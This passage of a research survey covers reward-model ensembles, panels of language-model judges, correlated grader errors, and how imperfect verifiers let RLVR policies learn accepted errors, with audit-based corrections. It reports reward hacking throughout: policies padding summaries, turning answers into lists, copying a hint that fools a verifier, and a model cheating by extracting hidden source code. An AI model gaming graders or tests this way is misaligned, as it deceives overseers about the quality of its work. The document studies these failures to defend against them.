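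On held-out data from the same source, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At 3 billion parameters, they averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two models with the same pretraining scored 64 candidate summaries, they gave the same one the highest score 43% of the time. For two models with different pretraining, the rate was 26%.

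The reward models also scored the winning summaries differently. The average summary scored 0.67, while a model scored its own top choice from 64 candidates at 2.88. Other models with the same pretraining scored that choice at 2.63, and models with different pretraining scored it at 2.35. Checking a model against others with the same pretraining therefore revealed less than half as much overstatement as checking it against models with different pretraining. Even the models with different pretraining may have overrated the summary, since they were trained on the same preference data.

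The table shows how often the best-of-K response beat a response from the starting policy, according to a larger T5 reward model. The reward models used for selection had 3 billion parameters, and each ensemble had five members.

| Selected by | Reddit summaries, K = 64 | Dialogue, K = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Fine-tuning seeds, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
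| Pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Pretraining seeds, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Using reward models with different pretraining seeds raised the gain from averaging their scores on Reddit summaries from 2.0 to 4.7 percentage points. The difference was smaller on dialogue. Averaging was usually the best way to combine the scores, or close to it, although more pessimistic rules did slightly better on Reddit summaries with smaller reward models.

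Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further, and the evaluator's scores sometimes fell as a result. In the dialogue task with the smallest reward models, halving the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the score from 1.03 to −0.35 for single reward models, from 1.50 to 0.04 for the mean of five fine-tuning seeds, and from 1.75 to 1.22 for the mean of five pretraining seeds. Separate pretraining thus prevented most of the drop. With the largest reward models, the same change in the penalty raised all three scores.

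The evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it could share their errors. The researchers therefore also had PaLM 2, a general language model from Google, compare responses. Ensembles still beat single reward models, but PaLM 2's comparisons showed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as policies moved further from their starting point.

### Exploits that every member rewarded

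Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for changes in the trained policies' outputs that even the ensembles with separate pretraining failed to prevent. They found five:

- In dialogue, about half of the responses became lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- The longest passage that these summaries copied from the post also doubled.
- Summaries of news articles became shorter.
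- They also contained fewer numbers.

The news summaries became short and vague because such summaries make few claims that the article could fail to support, so every reward model gave them high scores. This is probably why ensembles brought only small gains on that task. The lists are harder to explain, because preferred and rejected responses in the training data contained them equally often. When the five members were used individually, only three led to lists in about half of all responses, but training on the mean of all five did so too.

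According to the researchers, ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extend the same pattern in the same direction.

For example, suppose that five reward models have all learned to give longer summaries higher scores, adding 0.9, 0.95, 1, 1.05 and 1.1 points per 100 extra characters. If a policy adds 500 characters of padding, the mean score rises by 5 points and the minimum by 4.5. The variance penalty with λ = 0.5 deducts only 0.06 points from the mean, because all five models reward the padding by similar amounts.

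The kind of error in the labels may also explain why Coste and colleagues were more optimistic about ensembles. Random labelling errors may mislead models with different seeds in different ways. But if human annotators tend to prefer longer answers, every model trained on their labels can learn the same preference.

### Comparisons on newer reward models

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested ensembles of four reward models and combined their scores using either the minimum or a variance penalty. The proxy models had between 774 million and 2.7 billion parameters, the policy had 7 billion, and an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3 supplied the gold scores. Most of the methods they compared still overoptimised. They attributed the ensembles' failures to unfamiliar responses that all four members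 overrated.

Their alternative uses a single reward model that also predicts which tokens (words or pieces of words) are likely to come next in the responses it was trained on. If a policy uses a token that has no support in that data, the training algorithm assigns the token the lowest possible value. In a test on responses from ordinary training runs, the reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the responses contained only supported tokens, but on 58.1%, not far above chance, when they contained unsupported ones. With the new method, the gold score kept rising and reached a higher level than with any of the other methods.

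Fu and Xue tried to get the benefits of an ensemble from one model. They copied some of the layers in a language model to make eight "experts". One shared expert processes every token, and a router sends each token to a few of the other seven. After training on preferences, they merged the experts into a single layer by taking a weighted average, with a weight of 0.75 on the shared expert. The merged model runs as fast as an ordinary reward model, while an ensemble of four took 4.04 times as long. Training took about two hours, compared with one hour for a single model and four for the ensemble.

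Fu and Xue then trained policies with reward models of 1.1 billion parameters and had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, compare the results. The policy trained on the best merged model beat the one trained on the mean of four reward models in 22.0% of comparisons and lost in 17.6%, with ties in the rest. A version that used four routed experts per token instead of six won 11.8% and lost 17.1% against the mean. The merged models generally achieved higher gold scores than a weight average of three reward models, but their scores still peaked and then declined. All the reward models in this comparison were weak. On a set of human preferences about helpfulness, the single model chose the preferred response only 44.6% of the time, worse than guessing, compared with 55.0% for the mean of four and 57.6% for the best merged model.

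Larger reward models still have serious weaknesses. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs in which one response had a specific flaw, such as invented authority or missing caveats. The models preferred the sound response in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs overall, but each did poorly on at least one kind of flaw. An ensemble would probably help with some flaws more than others. For one kind of false authority, accuracy ranged from 33.9% to 98.4%, so the better models could outweigh the worse ones. For one kind of broken reasoning, the best model reached only 78.6%. How much averaging could help depends on whether the models failed on the same pairs, which these rates don't show.

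Liu and colleagues propose editing a single reward model instead. They take examples in which the model preferred the flawed response, find the directions in its internal representation that distinguish flawed responses from sound ones, and remove them from the scoring layer. The edit raised accuracy on the targeted flaws by an average of 21.1 percentage points, 13.7 points more than the better of two fine-tuning methods. The method could remove an exploit that every member of an ensemble rewards, but only after someone has found the exploit and collected examples of it.

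Other methods estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) replaces each score with a normal distribution and subtracts a penalty based on the distribution's spread. The same procedure can be applied to each member of an ensemble. *From Curiosity to Caution* uses the base policy's responses to school mathematics problems to train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features. If the prediction is poor, the response is probably unfamiliar, so the method lowers its score. Unlike disagreement between reward models, this measure could flag an unfamiliar response even when every model would score it highly.

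### The cost of pessimistic rules

Pessimistic rules can also penalise good responses. Reward models may disagree about a response because it exploits some of them, or because it is good in a way that the training data did not cover. The second reason is why taking the minimum score in the earlier table failed to select the best answer.

Picking the answer with the highest minimum score works worse than picking the one with the highest mean, even when there are no tricks and no unusual answers. In the worked example with 32 candidates and five graders with ρ = 0.4, the winner's true quality is 1.68 using the mean, about 1.66 using the variance penalty with λ = 0.5, and about 1.60 using the minimum. The minimum is a less reliable guide to quality because the minimum of five independent normal errors has more than twice the variance of their average.

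The experiments show a similar trade-off. In Fu and Xue's tests, the policy trained on the mean lost to their best merged model by 4.4 percentage points, while the policy trained with the variance penalty lost by 10.2 and the one trained on the minimum lost by 16.8. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the minimum did worse overall than the other rules. Pessimism did help in the experiments of Coste and colleagues, who used noisy labels and, in many of their tests, very small reward models. Pessimism is probably most useful when individual members make large errors that the others do not share.

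Choosing the size of the penalty in advance is difficult. Hahami and colleagues suggest setting λ to 1/(2β), where β is the KL penalty used in training. Coste and colleagues used a KL penalty of 0.01, which would give λ = 50, at least 100 times the values of 0.1 and 0.5 that they reported using. In the earlier table, the unusual answer would then score −25.8 and the plain one 1.1, so the rule would choose the plain answer, as the minimum does. The suggestion comes from theory and assumes that the variance measures uncertainty accurately. With only five members, the estimated variance typically has a relative error of about 71%.

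*Pessimism's Paradox* reports that keeping a reasoning model close to a reference model while it trains on a fixed dataset can increase reward hacking when the model later learns from its own graded outputs.

Dai and colleagues object that ensemble penalties also change the scores of familiar responses, which the reward model could already judge reasonably well, and so may lead training away from the best of them. Their own method avoids this by penalising only tokens that the preference data do not support. However, this means the policy can improve only within the range of responses that the data support. The method steers the policy away from better answers outside that range, just as it does from responses that exploit the reward model.

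## Panels of language-model judges

A panel is an ensemble of language-model judges. The judges need no preference data of their own, so a developer can quickly put together a panel of models from several companies. Because these models differ in training data and design, the developer hopes they also make different mistakes.

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They replaced GPT-4, then the usual choice of judge, with three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. In the question-answering tests, each judge used the question and a reference answer to mark a model's answer correct or incorrect, and the majority decided the panel's verdict. The table shows agreement with human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. "Exact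 match" is a simple program that checks whether the model's answer contains the reference answer's wording.

| Grader | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.651 | 0.827 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

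The panel agreed with people better than GPT-4 did on all three datasets, and cost seven to eight times less. But GPT-4 was a weak baseline. Every panel member agreed with people better than GPT-4 did on Natural Questions, and telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa there from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel's kappa was higher than its own best member's by 0.014 and 0.004 on two datasets and lower by 0.006 on the third. The panel did better at ranking chat models, where its scores had a correlation of 0.917 with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, compared with 0.883 for the best single judge.

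Panels also reduced favouritism. In one test, each model that served as a judge gave itself higher marks than the other judges did. Pooling the verdicts dilutes that bias.

### Nine judges, two effective votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a larger panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main test used 1,000 sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset. Each judge classified whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. 100 people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the most common label as the truth.

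The nine judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.391, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). Its majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, Qwen3-32B.

All nine judges agreed on 319 items. They were right on 290 of these (90.9%) and chose the same wrong label on the other 29. If the judges were independent and each were right 68% of the time, roughly the average here, all nine would be right on only about 31 items in 1,000 (0.68⁹ ≈ 0.031), and they would almost never all choose the same wrong label. Unanimity among real judges is common, and it is weaker evidence of a correct verdict than it looks. A developer who sent only disputed verdicts to human reviewers would miss an error in one of every eleven unanimous ones.

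Kohli repeated the test on three other datasets. SNLI uses the same task with different sentences. In AlphaNLI, judges choose the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench they choose the better of two responses to a prompt. The last column gives the accuracy that Kohli estimated for independent judges.

| Dataset | Effective number | Panel | Best judge | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
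| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Kohli identified the best judge using the same items on which it was scored, which slightly overstates its accuracy, but luck alone is unlikely to explain a lead of 6.5 points on SNLI. The best judge also varied by task, with Qwen3-32B leading on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench. A developer without trusted labels wouldn't know which judge to pick, and a panel at least avoids relying on a single bad one. If the developer has enough labels to identify the best judge, using it alone may be cheaper and more accurate.

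Kohli reconciles these results with those of Verga and colleagues by saying that they compared a panel with the average judge. But Verga and colleagues list results for every judge separately, and their panel beat its best member on some tasks. A more likely explanation is that their three judges were closer in accuracy, so the weaker ones diluted the best one's vote less.

### Simulating independent votes

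The estimate for independent judges had to allow for the fact that some items are harder than others. Kohli's simulation did this in three steps:

1. Sort the items into three groups according to how much the human annotators disagreed about them.
2. For each judge and each group, count how often the judge gave each label when the true label was entailment, neutral or contradiction.
3. For each item, draw nine votes separately at those rates and take the majority. Repeat this 10,000 times.

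The simulated judges are as accurate as the real ones, confuse the same labels and do worse on the harder groups. They differ only in having no tendency to fail on the same items within a group. Their majority was right on 94.0% of MNLI items, 22.0 percentage points more than the real panel's. This is plausible, since the majority of nine independent judges would be right about 95% of the time if each judge were right 68% of the time and split its mistakes evenly between the two wrong labels.

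Shared difficulty explains little of the gap. Grouping items by difficulty accounted for 6.8% of it on MNLI with three groups and 13.5% with ten. Even with ten groups, 66% to 87% of the gap remained unexplained across the datasets. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, which keeps the effect of difficulty but breaks any other link between the judges. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

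Kohli measures difficulty by human disagreement, which is a weakness because some items may be easy for people but hard for every language model. The simulation counts the resulting mistakes as correlated errors instead of shared difficulty. This matters for explaining the correlation but much less for relying on the panel, because the judges are wrong together in either case.

### Better voting and more judges

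If some judges are more reliable than others, a weighted vote might do better than a simple majority. Kohli tried two methods. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, and the other weights each judge's vote by its accuracy on items with known answers. The best result, on AlphaNLI, closed 10.5% of the gap to independent voting. On MNLI, weighting by accuracy closed less than 1% of the gap, and Dawid–Skene did worse than the simple majority.

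A third method gave less weight to judges whose errors were highly correlated with the others'. It closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench, but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, so no weighting could have corrected those. On most of the panel's other errors, at least one judge was right, but fixed weights can't shift towards whichever judge is right on a given item.

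Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or making the judges' answers more random didn't help either, leaving the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and cut the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Removing any one of six judges raised accuracy, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it the most, by 1.3 points.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 judges on MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI. The panel was worth between 1.97 and 2.23 independent judges by Kohli's measure, no more than Kohli's panel of nine. Its votes reproduced the full spread of human labels, including disagreement, about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would, depending on the dataset. The researchers estimate that adding more judges like these would never raise that figure above about 4.

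Choosing the members carefully was more promising. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them with weaker ones whose errors were less similar. This improved accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points in all eight combinations of dataset and panel size and made the panels' errors more diverse. The judges they removed ranked in the top six for accuracy, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. But they chose and scored these panels on the same items, so the gains may be smaller on new ones.

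### Five graders under selection

These items were fixed in advance, and nobody was optimising against the panels. Afrin and Shihab instead tested graders under best-of-K selection on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers.

They formed all 31 possible panels from five graders, ranging from single graders to all five together. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each problem, and each panel picked the answer it scored highest. An answer's true quality was 1 if it was correct and 0 if it wasn't. The paper calls the graders judges, but they appear to be the reward models from its other experiments, so the results apply only indirectly to panels of prompted language models. Three of the reward models belong to one family.

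Using all five graders instead of one raised the average quality of the selected answers by 0.028 (95% interval 0.003 to 0.058), or about three more correct answers per hundred problems. It also reduced the amount by which scores overstated the quality of the selected answers by 0.107 (0.080 to 0.139). The single-grader results are averaged over all five graders, so the comparison doesn't depend on which one a developer started with.

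The researchers also compared six ways of using the five graders, and none reliably selected better answers than the plain mean. The mean selected a correct answer on 12 of the 120 test problems. The minimum, an uncertainty penalty and weights based on the graders' error covariances each did so on 13, and the best single grader did so on 9. A perfect grader would have selected a correct answer on 44.

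The experiment could have missed a useful difference between the rules because the generator produced so few correct answers. It solved only 3% of the problems. For 59% of the problems, none of its 32 answers was correct, so the choice of panel made no difference there. A stronger generator would give the graders more correct answers to find, but it might also write more convincing wrong ones. The experiment also involved no training, so the generator could not learn which answers the graders scored highly.

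### Why models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random guesses.

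Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after allowing for these links. On Helm, the researchers' regression predicts that two models of average accuracy give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, rising to 74% for two models one standard deviation above average. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy adds only 5 points, less than sharing a company or an architecture.

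Models from different companies can also be very similar. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also looked at whether more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure compares the observed agreement between two models, A, with the agreement E expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

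(A − E)/(1 − E).

Suppose two models are each right on 70% of questions with four options. Independent models would both be right 49% of the time and would choose the same wrong option 3% of the time, so E is 0.52. If the models actually agree on 70% of questions, the measure is 0.18/0.48, or about 0.38. The full version uses the probabilities each model assigns to the options, so it also accounts for confidence.

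The researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty probably wasn't the main reason. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

Some of the trend may come from mistakes in the answer keys. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining "errors" are correct answers that a faulty key marks wrong, and good models would agree on those. Both studies used models available by mid-2025 and mainly multiple-choice questions, so they can't show how similar today's models are when they grade long responses. But Kohli found a similar pattern among judges. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the effective number from 2.18 to 1.93, because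 the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

Judges also score models too highly when those models make mistakes similar to their own, because a judge is likely to mark a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same answer. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underestimated the accuracy of stronger ones.

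Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on 39 models and found that every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after they controlled for accuracy. For instance, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version. If every judge on a panel shares a misconception with the policy it is grading, training may reinforce the misconception.

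### Separating quality from shared bias

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue in *CARE* that a better way of combining scores can correct for some of the errors judges share. In their model, a judge's score depends on the response's quality and on confounders, which are other features, such as length or style, that influence several judges at once. Neither is observed directly, but both affect how the judges' scores vary together.

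For numerical scores, CARE splits the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix into one part that represents direct links between particular judges and another that represents hidden factors affecting many judges. It assumes that the strongest hidden factor is quality, and weights each judge according to how strongly its scores reflect that factor. A related version for yes-or-no verdicts divides the judges into three groups and uses patterns across all three. On 12 public benchmarks, CARE reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other methods.

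Whether CARE can help against proxy gaming depends on two assumptions:

- **Quality is the strongest shared influence on the scores.** This is reasonable for a varied set of ordinary responses, but training can change it. If a policy's responses become similar in quality and differ mainly in how much padding they contain, the strongest factor may be padding, and CARE would then reward it. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the right factor when the assumption is in doubt.
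- **Confounders affect the judges in a different pattern from quality.** If every judge responds equally to quality and equally to length, length becomes a shared error, which the scores alone cannot reveal. The theory behind the numerical version assumes that the two patterns are orthogonal, or close to it. When all judges are equally noisy and equally sensitive to quality, exact orthogonality means that length raises some judges' scores and lowers others' by the same total, so a plain average would already cancel its effect.

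CARE should therefore help most when some judges track quality much better than others. Kohli expects methods like CARE to face the same limit as other weighted votes, but didn't test this. In the GSM8K experiment, CARE picked a correct answer for 11 problems and the plain mean did so for 12, a difference too small to favour either.

### Mixing kinds of grader

Using judges from different companies makes their errors only modestly more independent. On MNLI, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for two judges from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families. Li and colleagues found that the benefit of mixing providers varied by task.

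Combining different kinds of grader, such as judges, people and automatic tests, may work better because they fail for different reasons. In the question-answering experiments, exact match rejected correct answers that gave dates in a different format, while Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 made mistakes because it relied on its background knowledge instead of comparing the answer with the reference. Exact match was less accurate than the panel's members on all three datasets, but a less accurate grader can still be useful if its errors are independent of the other graders' errors.

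If the five graders in the earlier example (ρ = 0.4) are judges, their average error has a variance of 0.52. Adding a sixth judge of the same kind lowers it to 0.50. Adding a test whose errors have twice the variance but are independent of the judges' lowers it to 0.42, even if the test gets the same weight as each judge. The average true quality of the candidate chosen from 32 would then be 1.74, compared with 1.69 with the sixth judge. At that weight, the test would be the better addition as long as its error variance was less than five times a judge's.

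People's errors may also be less correlated than those of judges. Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones on the three sentence datasets, which implies an average correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. However, Kohli simulated people by drawing labels at random from the 100 given to each item, rather than following individual annotators. The majority label among those 100 also defined the correct answer, so a mistake that most people share would count as correct.

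None of these studies compares a panel that mixes different kinds of judges with an equally large panel of language models from different companies. Kohli leaves open whether panels of people and models would be more independent. Afrin and Shihab argue that an exact verifier and a separate judge would be a more trustworthy pair of quality measures than two closely related language models, but they haven't tested such a pair as a panel. The calculation above also assumes that the judges' errors stay independent of the test's errors during training, but a policy may learn to produce bad outputs that both accept.

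## Why some labels must come from outside the graders

Averaging graders' scores, reweighting their votes and penalising disagreement all use only the graders' scores. No method of combining scores can reveal an error that every grader makes, because the same scores could have come from graders who were right.

Suppose a policy writes two responses, A and B, equally often, and two graders score both. The table gives two versions of the truth.

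| Response | Scores | Quality, version 1 | Errors, version 1 | Quality, version 2 | Errors, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2, 2.8 | 3 | 0.2, −0.2 | 1 | 2.2, 1.8 |
| B | 1.1, 0.9 | 1 | 0.1, −0.1 | 3 | −1.9, −2.1 |

In version 1, the graders are nearly right, and choosing the response with the higher average score gives the better one. In version 2, they overrate A by about 2 and underrate B by about 2, so the same rule gives the worse one. The scores and the graders' disagreement are identical in both versions, so a developer who has only the scores can't tell which version is true.

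Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. Their proof uses any quantity h that varies from response to response and averages zero over the policy's responses. Adding h to each response's true quality and subtracting it from every grader's error changes the shared error but leaves every score the same, because each score is the sum of quality, error and any fixed offset b. Requiring h to average zero only excludes a constant, which would belong in b. The argument holds for any number of graders or responses. Methods that estimate shared error from scores alone must therefore assume something about it. CARE, for example, assumes that quality is the strongest shared influence.

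Shared error also affects comparisons between systems. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better only when they ignored the judges' shared errors. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share.

### How accepted errors spread during training

*Verifier Errors in RLVR*, a preprint by Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), studies how a single imperfect verifier affects a policy during training. In RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), an automatic verifier gives each response a reward of 1 or 0. The verifier in the paper's model never changes and accepts every correct response, but it also accepts some wrong ones, here called accepted errors. Training takes infinitely small steps along the exact gradient of the reward.

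Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and w the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The policy is correct with probability p(1 − w), but the average reward is p. If p rises from 70% to 80% and w from 30% to 45%, the average reward rises but correctness falls from 49% to 44%.

To find out when w grows, the researchers divide responses into correct ones (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability, which is the direction in which changing the model's weights raises that logarithm fastest. The share w grows exactly when

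(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + w‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The left-hand term, which the researchers call leakage, is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct ones. For example, correct responses might end with a confident line more often than rejected ones, and accepted errors more often still. The other term, called hack bias, is never negative. It arises because accepted errors receive part of the reward, which shifts the update towards them, and it increases with w.

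The simplest case has one prompt and three possible responses, one from each group, each with its own adjustable score (a logit). Training raises the logit of each accepted response in proportion to its current probability. If the accepted error has a probability of 0.3 and the correct response 0.2, their logits rise at rates of 0.15 and 0.10, so the error's lead grows. In this case w grows whenever the accepted error is more likely than the correct response.

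Moya and colleagues simulated a policy that chose from a fixed list of responses to each of eight prompts. Its acceptance rate started at two thirds. The table shows the two terms at the start of training, calculated from their formulas.

| Starting w | Leakage | Hack bias | Sum | Correctness during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | Rose |
| 0.3 | −1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | Rose, then fell |
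| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Fell |
| 0.3 | +1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | Rose briefly, then fell |
| 0.3 | −3 | 1.2 | −1.8 | Rose |

A positive sum means w is growing, but correctness falls only once that growth outweighs the gain from higher acceptance. The three rows with a starting share of 0.3 differ only in the features of the rejected responses. So the number of accepted errors a policy makes is not enough to predict whether training will make it worse.

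### What the training record cannot reveal

Suppose a monitor has access to the whole training record, including every prompt, response and verdict, as well as the model's weights and gradients. If the verifier accepts all correct responses, every rejected response is wrong. Each accepted response could be correct or wrong, and the record would be the same either way. Moya and colleagues derive three limits from this.

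Training would produce the same record if every accepted response were correct, so the record cannot show whether any accepted responses are wrong. A monitor based only on this record is therefore as likely to raise an alarm when there are no errors as when there are.

Even given that some accepted responses are wrong, the monitor cannot identify which ones. If the accepted responses are labelled correct or wrong in any way and every label is then swapped, the record fits both labellings. The monitor's verdict on a given response is right under one labelling and wrong under the other, so its probability of error is 50% or more under at least one of them.

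No rule that uses only the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without any loss of correct responses, even though reducing accepted errors does not require finding each one. This is because an update that makes accepted errors rarer under one labelling makes correct responses rarer under the swapped labelling.

This last limit applies to common precautions such as a KL penalty. If the divergence from a reference model is D, the probability of an accepted error stays within √(D/2) of its value under the reference. This bound restricts how far the probability can move but not in which direction, and it has no effect once D reaches 2. Moya and colleagues also tested a penalty on the size of the reward gradient. At its strongest setting, the penalty reduced accepted errors without losing correct responses at fewer than 25% of the recorded times under one labelling, and at none of them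 under the swapped labelling.

These worst-case results rule out a monitor that works for every possible labelling, but a monitor that uses outside knowledge of the task can dismiss many labellings in advance. In some reasoning tasks, for example, a model should infer a general rule from examples, but the verifier checks only whether the examples end up with the right labels. Models trained this way often list the labels instead of inferring the rule. A monitor designed to check for a rule can flag those lists without any trusted labels. METR likewise recognised cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol because it knew that extracting hidden source code was not a legitimate way to solve the task. But such knowledge helps only with exploits that someone can recognise.

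### Correcting the update with audits

Moya and colleagues use trusted labels from audits of accepted responses to change the training update itself, in a method they call projected audit correction:

1. The policy writes a batch of responses, and the verifier accepts or rejects each one.
2. Each accepted response is audited with a known probability α.
3. For each audited response that turns out to be wrong, the method computes the gradient of its log-probability and divides it by α. All other responses count as zero.
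4. The average over the whole batch, including unaudited responses, estimates the direction in which accepted errors become more likely fastest.
5. The method removes the part of this direction that lies along the reward gradient (the projection).
6. It subtracts λ times what remains from the ordinary update.

Dividing by α is inverse-propensity weighting. If α is 0.25, each audited error counts four times because, on average, three others went unaudited. The estimate is unbiased even if some responses are more likely to be audited than others, as long as every accepted response has a known, positive chance of an audit. The estimate becomes noisier as α falls.

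The projection protects correct responses. Suppose a model has only two adjustable weights, and the gradient is (2, −1) for the probability of correct responses and (2, 1) for the probability of accepted errors. The reward gradient is their sum, (4, 0). Subtracting (2, 1) from it would lower the probability of accepted errors at a rate of 5, but also that of correct responses at a rate of 3, because both probabilities rise with the first weight. Projection removes the part of (2, 1) that lies along the reward gradient, leaving (0, 1). Subtracting this instead lowers the probability of accepted errors at a rate of 1 and raises that of correct responses at the same rate, so total acceptance grows as fast as before.

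The ordinary update in this example raises accepted errors at a rate of 8, so λ must exceed 8 before they start to fall. In general, Moya and colleagues show that if audits cover all the accepted errors the policy produces, then after training time t

w(t) ≤ w(0)e^(−λκt) + (D/4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt)).

Here D is an upper limit on the pressure towards accepted errors, and κ is a lower limit on the correction's effectiveness. The initial share of errors fades, but constant pressure can leave a share of up to D/4λκ. Both limits must hold throughout training, which nobody can check in advance.

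### The experiment at three audit rates

The researchers tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. Each prompt gave six digits and a table for replacing each digit with a pair of digits, so the correct answer had 12 digits. The verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt also included a hint with a wrong beginning but the correct last two digits, so copying it earned the full reward.

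The model first learned from a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers. It then trained with GRPO for 20 rounds, writing 320 responses in total. The table gives percentages of responses to 32 test prompts, averaged over five random seeds. For correctness, it also gives the standard deviation across seeds.

| Method | α | Correct | Accepted | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | – | 30.5 | 69.5 | 39.1 |
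| GRPO alone | – | 2.2 ± 2.4 | 99.4 | 97.2 |
| Projected correction | 1 | 97.2 ± 2.0 | 98.9 | 1.7 |
| Projected correction | 0.5 | 93.9 ± 4.6 | 99.1 | 5.2 |
| Projected correction | 0.25 | 95.2 ± 2.1 | 99.5 | 4.4 |
| Unprojected correction | 1 | 98.4 ± 2.6 | 99.7 | 1.2 |
| Unprojected correction | 0.5 | 97.2 ± 2.0 | 99.1 | 1.9 |
| Unprojected correction | 0.25 | 96.1 ± 1.1 | 99.5 | 3.4 |

With GRPO alone, the model learned to copy the hint almost every time, and the reward rose nearly to its maximum. Audits prevented this at all three rates and in every seed. At α = 0.25, the projected correction used an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 292.6 at α = 1, and correctness was only about two percentage points lower.

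The unprojected correction ended slightly higher than the projected one at every rate, but the projection helped earlier in training. With full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it after five rounds, and 98.1% and 90.0% after ten. The strong final result of the unprojected correction is less surprising given that, with λ = 1, subtracting the gradient for accepted errors from the reward gradient leaves the gradient for correct responses, which training directly on trusted labels would also follow. However, the experiment scaled its corrections differently and did not compare them with direct training on the labels.

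The test was also easy for audits. The labels were exact, there was one obvious exploit, and 39.1% of the initial responses were accepted errors, so even sparse auditing found examples immediately. If an exploit appeared in one response in a thousand, auditing at α = 0.25 across 320 responses would have only about an 8% chance of finding an example.

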